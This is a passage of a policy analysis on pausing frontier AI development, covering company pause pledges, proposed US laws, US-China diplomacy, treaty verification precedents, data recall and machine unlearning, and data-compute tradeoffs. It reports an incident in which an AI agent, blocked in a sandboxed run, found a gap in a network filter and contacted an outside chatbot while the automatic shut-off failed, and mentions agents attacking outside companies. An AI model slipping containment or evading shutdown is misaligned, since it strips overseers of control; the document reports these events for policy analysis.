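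By June 2026, Anthropic had said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also explained that verification would be hard because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and because whoever secretly continued could inherit the lead. Anthropic treats detecting a violation as a lower standard than verifying compliance, but expects even detection to be much harder than for other technologies. A credible pause would also need rules for when it starts, when it ends and who decides. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change which company was in the lead.

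Lawfare describes this as a market leader saying publicly that it is prepared to stop developing its most lucrative products. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for the sale only days before it called for a pause. The promise requires little of Anthropic until its condition is met, and that condition depends on rivals in several countries. But Anthropic also promised to help build the verification systems, so outsiders can judge the offer partly by how much work the company puts into them.

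In July, employees of frontier companies signed a letter saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Their request was narrower than many headlines suggested. The blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now. The Institute for Progress found the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies, and turned the request into 23 preparatory measures, including prizes for verification tools, a fully verifiable data centre, and joint US-Chinese work on guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities.

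In his September essay, Amodei went further and asked the industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first. The second may need the US government to waive antitrust law, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), because competitors that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

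Under the proposal in Amodei's essay, training would continue but companies would take more time to make each model safe, so it is not a pause as defined here. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted to keep the democracies' lead over China as large as possible and called a global agreement on the pace of development "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He also supported tighter limits on selling China chips and chipmaking equipment. His third step requires Chinese cooperation, yet China has good reason to see the export limits as an attempt to hold it back.

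*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival companies backed Amodei, but that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had spoken against a slowdown two days before the essay appeared. Neither government was interested. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude China from global governance (both quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes the risks worse but does not want the company that is winning the race to set its speed.

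In November, Amodei ruled out the stronger measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and safe development is possible. He instead proposes a law with testing, resident evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. This position is hard to reconcile with the June offer. Together they could mean that Anthropic would pause under conditions that its chief executive does not expect, but better verification would still leave his objection that a pause is undesirable.

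Anthropic's lobbying has also drawn criticism. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a rival bill already under discussion and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to block than it was under existing law.

### OpenAI's two pauses

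OpenAI's pauses show what a company will do without an agreement. It paused in August because of the attack on Hugging Face and because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company kept its largest planned run on hold after the two-week pause while it used smaller training runs to study how the models behaved and to test its safeguards.

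OpenAI said the work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference being monitored. OpenAI accepted these burdens while its competitors were free to continue.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent was practising searches on a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filter and asked an outside chatbot for help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shut-off did not work and that staff ended the run by hand, more than two hours after they received an alert. OpenAI had introduced its 30-minute rule for alerts a month earlier.

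OpenAI then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools. It would restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and finished further attacks on its own defences. The pause ended on 1 October. The company decided never to resume training the model involved, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

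The two pauses show that a company can stop its most valuable work within days and say exactly what would let it start again. But both were responses to security failures that OpenAI could fix by itself, so they don't show whether a company would stay stopped for years while its systems worked properly and a competitor caught up. The failed shut-off also suggests that a government would want its own people on site, even at a company that is trying to comply.

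### What governments could stop by law

The US government has already taken AI models off the market. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely, for 20 days according to Parekh. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and offer parts of it only to restricted groups. Two of the world's most valuable private companies complied within weeks. The controls limited who could use finished models but did not stop either company from training new ones.

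Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
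| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The release of any advanced model without prior approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release, unsafe internal use, and growth in capabilities or inputs beyond set limits |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. Its regulator could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Compute is an input, so a strict enough limit could amount to a pause. The regulator could also require a certain level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft has Democratic sponsors and one Republican sponsor.

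Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed, so the same chips could complete nearly 19 such runs before the main rules took effect.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban related exports and the construction of new AI computing capacity in the United States. The ban would be easy to enforce because large data centres are hard to hide, and the export restrictions would make it harder for companies to build abroad instead. But companies could still train stronger models on the chips they already have.

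Enforcing a national ban against a known company is far easier than finding a secret project. The government knows where the company's offices and main data centres are, who runs it and which cloud companies supply it. Evaluators inside the company could see staff preparing a large run, and employees could report a run that managers tried to disguise. The run would last long enough for officials to order a halt and go to court if the company ignored them. Judges can fine a company that defies an order and jail its executives. A company that obeyed would keep its customers and existing models, so defiance would put a very large business at risk.

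Fines alone might not be enough to enforce a pause. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act's rules, published in June and since revised, set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million, or about 0.04 per cent of the value of a company worth $1 trillion. A company that expected a forbidden model to give it a lasting lead could treat that as a modest fee. A halt order that officials can enforce in person would be a stronger deterrent.

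The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines but gives regulators less power over training. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could keep a dangerous model out of Europe but would have much weaker grounds for stopping an American company from training one at home. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it would not bind a government project.

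### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk regularly about AI. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The White House gave no date for opening the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)).

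Trump ruled out a slowdown as the summit ended. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that it leads China by at least a year. He also said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Resident Chinese inspectors would require that kind of opening. Trump's statements match the rankings, in the game above, of a country that mainly wants to lead.

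Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping the technology under human control. The United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just beforehand.

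None of the announced measures limits training or provides for inspections. Xi's statements are more favourable to a pause than Trump's, but a country that is behind gives up little by favouring restraint, and Xi has not publicly offered to open Chinese data centres to inspection. An American offer of mutual inspection would show whether China's position is more than diplomacy, but so far Washington has given Beijing no reason to reveal this.

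### Cheating, refusal and withdrawal

A pause can fail because a country secretly breaks it, never joins, or joins and later leaves. These failures need different remedies, though people often call them all "unenforceable". Inspectors can expose secret violations, but if a government openly refuses to take part, other countries can only persuade, pay or pressure it. Most treaties allow withdrawal, so the remaining members need enough warning to respond.

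The Biological Weapons Convention is a hard test of whether countries obey a ban on work that is easy to hide. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, with the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain as its official custodians. A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, but the treaty provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

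The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it operated under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged it in 1992.

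The Soviet Union's large, illegal germ weapons programme stayed hidden for well over a decade, even though thousands of people knew something about it. Plans that depend on whistleblowers are therefore less likely to work, at least in closed societies. Violations of a pause that relies on controlling chips would be harder to hide, because an AI data centre needs far more power and specialised equipment than a germ laboratory. Research on training methods would be easier to hide, as the Soviet programme was, because a small group can do it in an ordinary building.

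The United States could also tolerate being deceived, because it had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that paused AI while its rival secretly continued might have no comparable protection. Governments would therefore probably demand much stricter checks for AI than they accepted for biological weapons.

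Governments may not agree to such checks. In the 1990s, members of the convention began negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States had already renounced the weapons involved, but it rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the system would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. This strongly supports the view that governments will refuse, though the proposed visits were weaker than those in the AI draft.

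The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles shows how a lapse in verification can lead to a failure of enforcement. The treaty's mutual inspections worked well until they ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. With the inspections over, the two governments could not settle the accusation, and the only penalty available was to abandon the agreement, which the United States did in 2019.

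A pause on AI would be hardest to enforce if the United States openly refused it. American chip designers depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, so in principle the Netherlands and Taiwan could cut off the country's supply of new chips. But both rely on American military protection, so they are very unlikely to do it. The kind of power that Free Beacon credits with limiting nuclear weapons could help the United States enforce a pause on others, but nobody has similar power over the United States.

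Withdrawal is easier to plan for. The draft treaty's exit rules would give the other members time, although a country determined to leave might keep the large clusters it is supposed to surrender. Limits on the total number of chips would be more dependable because they restrict what a country could do on the day it left. The breakout-time proposal follows the same reasoning. If a departing member still needed two or three years to build a forbidden model, the others would have time to bargain or restart their own programmes.

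## Whether collected data can be recalled

Companies, universities and regulators have often tried to take back data that others had already copied. Their record is the best available test of the critics' claim that nobody can recall training data. Some of these efforts removed much of the data, but where many people held copies, nobody could show that all the copies were gone.

### Withdrawn research datasets

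In 2016, Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, for training face recognition systems. Microsoft had gathered the photographs from the web without asking the people in them, who included journalists and activists as well as film stars. The same year, researchers at Duke University published DukeMTMC, a dataset of video showing more than 2,000 people walking around the campus. Privacy researchers and the press criticized both datasets, and their makers withdrew them in the first half of 2019.

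In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which its makers never withdrew. They found that researchers kept using the first two after they were withdrawn. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), which summarises press coverage of the study, puts the number of papers built on such datasets in the hundreds.

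Some of the researchers used unaltered copies. MS-Celeb-1M, for example, was still on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for scientists. Others used derivatives, which are new datasets made by cleaning, cropping or relabelling an old one. One derivative of DukeMTMC contained cropped images of pedestrians for training models to recognise the same person on different cameras. Withdrawing the original did not remove these versions, which had their own names, makers and download pages. Microsoft had released MS-Celeb-1M for non-commercial research only, but developers had also published models trained on it, some under licences that allowed commercial use.

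Peng and colleagues want dataset makers to keep managing a dataset for as long as people use it. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* doubts that anyone would pay for this work or give researchers much credit for it. The Peng study is good evidence that taking down the official download page is not enough. It is weaker evidence about what a law could do, because neither withdrawal had legal force and nobody faced a penalty for ignoring it.

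Criminal law supported the withdrawal of the LAION-5B dataset. LAION, a German nonprofit, published it in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it had confirmed about 1,000 links to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took the whole list offline.

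LAION then compared its links with lists kept by child protection organisations. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which removed 2,236 suspect links, about one in every 2.5 million. It urged everyone to delete the old version and published information to help people clean datasets derived from it. Holders had good reasons to comply, because possessing child sexual abuse images is a serious crime in most countries and the replacement was nearly as large, but LAION could not check who still had the old version.

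LAION-5B is easier to recall than a text dataset because it holds links to images. When a website deletes an image, anyone who uses an old copy of the list later can no longer download the image from that site. A dataset such as FineWeb contains the text itself, so a copy stays complete even if the original pages are deleted.

### Cambridge Analytica

Personal records are harder to trace than research datasets because their holders seldom publish them. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, paid about 270,000 people to take a personality survey through a Facebook app. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan's company passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

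The survey scored each participant on five personality traits, including openness and extraversion, and their Facebook profiles showed which pages they had "liked". Analysts could use this data to fit a statistical model that predicted scores from likes, then use the model to estimate the personalities of friends who had never taken the survey. Deleting the survey answers would therefore have left the model and millions of estimated scores in place.

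Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015. It demanded that everyone involved delete the data, and Kogan and Cambridge Analytica certified that they had. Christopher Wylie, a former employee who had also held data, said he only had to fill in a form and send it back. In March 2018, The New York Times reported that it had seen some of the raw profile data, so at least one copy still existed more than two years after Facebook learned of the transfer, despite the certifications.

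Britain's Information Commissioner then obtained a warrant, and its investigators seized about 700 terabytes of data. They found signs that the company had planned to move its data abroad to escape regulators. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, found that the app had deceptively collected identifying information from users who had been told it would not. In 2019, more than a year after Cambridge Analytica went bankrupt, the FTC ordered it to destroy the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it.

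Facebook accepted a signature as proof of deletion and sent nobody to inspect the computers. An enforced recall could avoid both mistakes. Inspection would have helped with the holders Facebook knew about, but not with any copies those holders had already passed on.

### California's single deletion request

California has since required data brokers, businesses that collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, to delete personal data on request. The state's Delete Act of 2023 requires brokers to register, and since January 2026 residents have been able to send one deletion request to all of them through a website called DROP. More than 650 brokers were registered by October.

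Before DROP, a person had to approach each broker separately. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) examined how a sample of 250 registered brokers handled such requests and found that 43 per cent made it impossible to exercise every right the law grants. For *Let My Data Go* (2026), van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues sent requests to the registered brokers in late 2025 on behalf of two invented people. Most brokers seemed to comply, but many never replied. Brokers should have had little or no data on invented people, so the study tested whether they replied, not whether they deleted anything.

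DROP works by comparing codes, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). CalPrivacy is the state's privacy agency.

1. A resident enters details such as a name, email address and phone number. The site turns each one into a hash, which is always the same for the same input.
2. Each broker downloads the codes, hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches.
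3. If it finds one, it must delete everything it holds about that person, apart from information the law exempts.
4. It keeps the request on file and repeats the search at least every 45 days, in case it has acquired the person's data again.

Most recalls fail because deleted data comes back from another source. The last step addresses this problem, and it requires a broker to keep a little information about a person so that it can continue deleting their data. From January 2027, brokers will have to repeat the search every 30 days, according to Fox Rothschild's *California SB 923 Expands CCPA Deletion Rights* (2026).

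Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August 2026 and finish a first full cycle by 29 October, according to National Law Review's *CALPRIVACY REMINDER—DROP Cycle 1 Deadline Approaching*. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 people had signed up by the beginning of October. Of these, 99 per cent had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70 per cent by at least 100 brokers. By 24 November there were more than 600,000 users, with an average of over 200 deletions each, according to Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*. That is about 120 million deletions, though only around 1.5 per cent of Californians have used the site.

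The brokers report these figures themselves. Tobin (2026), who writes for a company that sells privacy services, points out in *The Fine Print* that a broker reports each result by choosing one of four codes, and that "record deleted" can mean it deleted a single field or a whole profile. A broker can leave backup copies in place until it restores them or uses them commercially.

The Delete Act requires data brokers to undergo an independent audit every three years from 2028. Under the rules that CalPrivacy proposed in November, the first reports would be due on 1 November 2028, 27 months after deletions began. Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* notes that auditors would have to test the deletion systems and could not rely mainly on management's word. This would be a much stricter check than Facebook's, which accepted Cambridge Analytica's assurance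 that it had deleted its data.

Much personal data lies outside the system. CalPrivacy's *How DROP works* explains that brokers need not delete public records, and that businesses may keep what customers gave them directly. Social media platforms, which hold far more private writing than any broker, can therefore keep that writing. A broker that cannot make an exact match must stop selling the data but may keep it. A buyer who bought a profile from a broker last year receives the deletion request only if that buyer is also a registered broker. People outside California cannot use the site.

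Some brokers also fail to register. In August, California fined LocateSmarter, an Iowa company, partly for registering late, and took action against another broker that had missed the deadline, according to *ICYMI* (2026), from Governor Newsom's office. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research that found hundreds of brokers on one state's register but missing from others.

DROP can work at this scale because the state has a list of the companies that hold the data and can fine them. No such list exists for people who have downloaded a web crawl. Brokers must now tell the state whether they sell data to developers of generative AI, which could help regulators trace some of it. But deleting a profile at the broker does not change a model already trained on it.

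### Orders to destroy models

The FTC has dealt with that problem by ordering companies to destroy models along with the data, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Its order against Cambridge Analytica was an early example, and several others followed.

| Company | Year | Data involved | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 2021 | Photos that people stored in an app | Photos from closed accounts, and face recognition models trained on users' pictures |
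| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Children's details, collected by a diet app without parents' consent | The details, and algorithms built with them |
| Ring | 2023 | Videos from customers' home cameras | Models and algorithms derived from videos that staff had unlawfully viewed |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Faces of shoppers | The images, and models or algorithms developed from them |
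| Avast | 2024 | Web browsing histories | The histories it had passed to a subsidiary, and products or algorithms derived from them |

All five companies accepted these terms in settlements. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, so somebody could have gone to prison if it was false. That is a deterrent for a company with an office, executives and employees who might report a lie.

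The orders were not meant to put anyone out of business, and they take little from a company. Everalbum, for example, had already closed its photo app and was selling face recognition under the name Paravision. It said its latest model used none of the app's pictures. Its staff still knew their methods and could find other pictures of faces to train on.

None of these companies had to give up a general-purpose language model. Having to destroy one would be a far heavier penalty. Repeating a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest known, would take nearly five months on 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed. An order to destroy a model could be a powerful punishment for breaking a pause, provided it came before anyone had copied the weights.

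### Copyright settlements and European erasure rights

The best-known copyright settlement over training data came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued Anthropic for downloading millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that training a model on books could be fair use, which needs no permission, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books.

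In a legal settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment. It could keep files that other lawsuits required it to preserve. The settlement did not require Anthropic to destroy or retrain any model, and it could not affect other people's copies of the same libraries.

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that courts should sometimes go further. They see copying a work without permission as a completed wrong, like theft, which the developer cannot undo by filtering the model's answers. They think a fair remedy may have to apply to the model itself, because some of the work's value persists in the weights. They assume that unauthorised training infringes copyright, which the judge in *Bartz* did not accept for books that a company had bought. The law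 is unsettled and differs from country to country.

Europeans have a more general right under Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets them demand that an organisation erase their personal data, with exceptions for purposes such as some scientific research. An organisation that has published the data must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it about the request, but the law does not guarantee that these steps will reach them.

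Whether the right to erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR applies to a trained model is still disputed. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people can make requests only about a system's inputs and outputs. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model may contain personal data, depending on the case, and that regulators could order a developer to erase an unlawfully used dataset or even the model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, regard erasing a whole model at one person's request as an extreme reading of Article 17, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data.

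### Why a model cannot simply forget

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of particular data from a model without discarding the model. A model has no known place that holds one person's details, whereas a database keeps them in a row that can be deleted without changing the other rows.

The reason lies in how training works. At each step the computer changes the weights slightly:

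*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* × *g*(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

*w*ₜ stands for all the weights at step *t*, *x*ₜ for the text used at that step, *η* for the size of the adjustment, and *g* for the direction of weight change that increases the error fastest. Suppose *x*ₜ is a page about a particular person. The page changes *w*ₜ₊₁, and every later adjustment starts from weights it has affected. Subtracting the original adjustment at the end would not undo its influence on those later steps.

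The sure way to remove a web page from a trained model is to take it out of the dataset and train again from the beginning, which researchers often call the gold standard. Retraining the larger Olmo 3 model to remove one page would take about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP again, slightly more than the draft treaty's cap. A strict pause could therefore prevent developers from using this method on their larger models.

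A retrained model may also still reproduce the page's information, because other pages may repeat it or the model may infer it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and finds that the model can still draw something very like him. Spiderman's appearance is a pattern spread over many documents, so deleting particular documents may not remove it.

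Some methods reduce the computation needed for retraining. One, called SISA, divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. With 20 parts, a deletion request means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. But 20 requests could easily involve most of the parts, and each model is weaker because it is trained on so little data. The developer also has to choose this design before training begins, so it cannot help with models that already exist.

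Most unlearning methods for language models therefore adjust the finished weights, while others filter the answers instead. Bogen and colleagues use "suppression" to mean stopping a model from producing certain content, as opposed to removing the influence of the data. Suppression can work well for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers. It is much less useful once other people have the weights, because they can leave out the filter.

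### What tests of unlearning have found

Tests published in 2025 suggest that changing a model's weights to remove information often only hides it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues further trained models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge, and could undo the best unlearning methods of the time within 16 training steps.

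*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, by Zhang and colleagues, shows that quantization can restore unlearned knowledge without extra training. Quantization means rounding a model's weights so that the file takes up less memory, and people routinely do it to run models on cheaper equipment. Before rounding, the models retained about 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to have forgotten. After rounding to four bits per weight, they retained 83 per cent. Unlearning had probably changed the weights so little that rounding erased many of the changes.

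Keeping data out from the start works much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on that subject. They could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so the filter did not protect against a user who already had the right documents.

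Distillation may offer a compromise between suppressing unwanted knowledge in a model and retraining the model without it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues first suppressed the knowledge and then trained a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate its answers. The copy learned the permitted abilities but little of the unwanted knowledge. It resisted relearning that knowledge about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and required 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. That is a useful saving, but it is still most of the computation of a training run, and the experiments used small models.

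Better unlearning methods may well appear, and they would help a developer that wants to remove something from its model. But a government could not use them to recall a model from an unwilling holder, because anyone with the original weights can decline to run the unlearning program.

### How much can be recalled

A government can make a known holder delete data. The FTC's orders, the *Bartz* settlement and the case of California's data brokers all support this. It is more certain when an inspector can examine the holder's systems and a false statement is a crime. Even then, the inspector learns only about systems the holder discloses or a search finds. These checks are enough to make a large company hesitate to lie, but they don't prove that no employee has a copy at home.

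Governments and website owners can also narrow future collection, but this does not affect a crawl that somebody saved in 2023. Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that within about a year, websites had put up notices barring AI crawlers from at least 5 per cent of the text in C4, Google's cleaned web dataset, and from at least 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. A crawler can ignore such a notice unless the site blocks the crawler or a law makes the notice binding. California's repeated deletions similarly limit future collection of personal records, and from January 2027 a second law will extend people's deletion rights to information that ordinary businesses obtained about them from others.

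Recalling every copy of a widely shared dataset is a different matter. Suppose that 1,000 people hold one, and that each independently has a 99 per cent chance of deleting it when told to. The probability that all of them do so is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. Raising each person's chance to 99.9 per cent improves the odds only to about 37 per cent, and this assumes that the government has a complete list of the holders. For the web crawls behind most language models, nobody has such a list. The critics are right that a universal recall could not be verified, and a single surviving copy of FineWeb would be enough for someone to make more.

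## Whether the data already collected is enough for stronger models

Nobody can take back every copy of the public web, so a government enforcing a pause has to assume that a violator already holds trillions of words of text. The amount of computation the violator can add mostly determines what it could build from that text.

### How data and compute trade off

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the standard result on how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. After training more than 400 language models, the researchers concluded that a developer who doubles the number of weights should also double the number of tokens. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights to Gopher's 280 billion but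 learned from over four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

The team described a model's error with a formula:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵅ + *B* ÷ *D*ᵝ

*L* is the error in predicting text, *N* the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens, and *E* the error that even a perfect model would make. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. Adding weights shrinks only the *N* term and adding text shrinks only the *D* term, so a developer who increases only one gains less and less.

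The resulting rule of thumb, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is about 20 tokens per weight. Combined with six FLOP per weight per token, it gives the best use of an amount of compute *C*:

*N* = √(*C* ÷ 120) and *D* = 20 × *N*

| Compute | Weights | Tokens | Share of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²³ FLOP (sixteen H100s for a year) | 41 billion | 0.8 trillion | 5 per cent |
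| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty's cap) | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 12 per cent |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (the largest known run) | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 270 per cent |

A violator with the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could make good use of only a twentieth of FineWeb in a year. It could train a smaller model on more text, but that model would be somewhat weaker. A bigger archive would help mainly by giving the violator better pages to choose from.

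Developers have since deliberately exceeded the 20-to-1 ratio, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run, which matters to a company with millions of users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the amount of training text per weight in openly released models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models use 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The larger model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 for each weight in use. By the usual rule, that took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly ten times the draft treaty's cap.

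### Reading the same text again

A developer that runs short of text can train on it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure what repetition costs. In one comparison, a model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with an error only 0.5 per cent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Repetition kept helping up to about 16 passes, after which the gains faded quickly. Their formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth is

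*D*′ = *U* + 15 × *U* × (1 − e^(−*R* ÷ 15))

where *U* is the number of different tokens and *R* is the number of passes after the first. Four passes over FineWeb would be worth about 56 trillion fresh tokens, more than the largest known run needs in the table above. Sixteen passes would be worth about 157 trillion.

The formula leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) reduced overfitting by penalising large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute, these methods could match what ordinary training would achieve with 5.17 times as much text.

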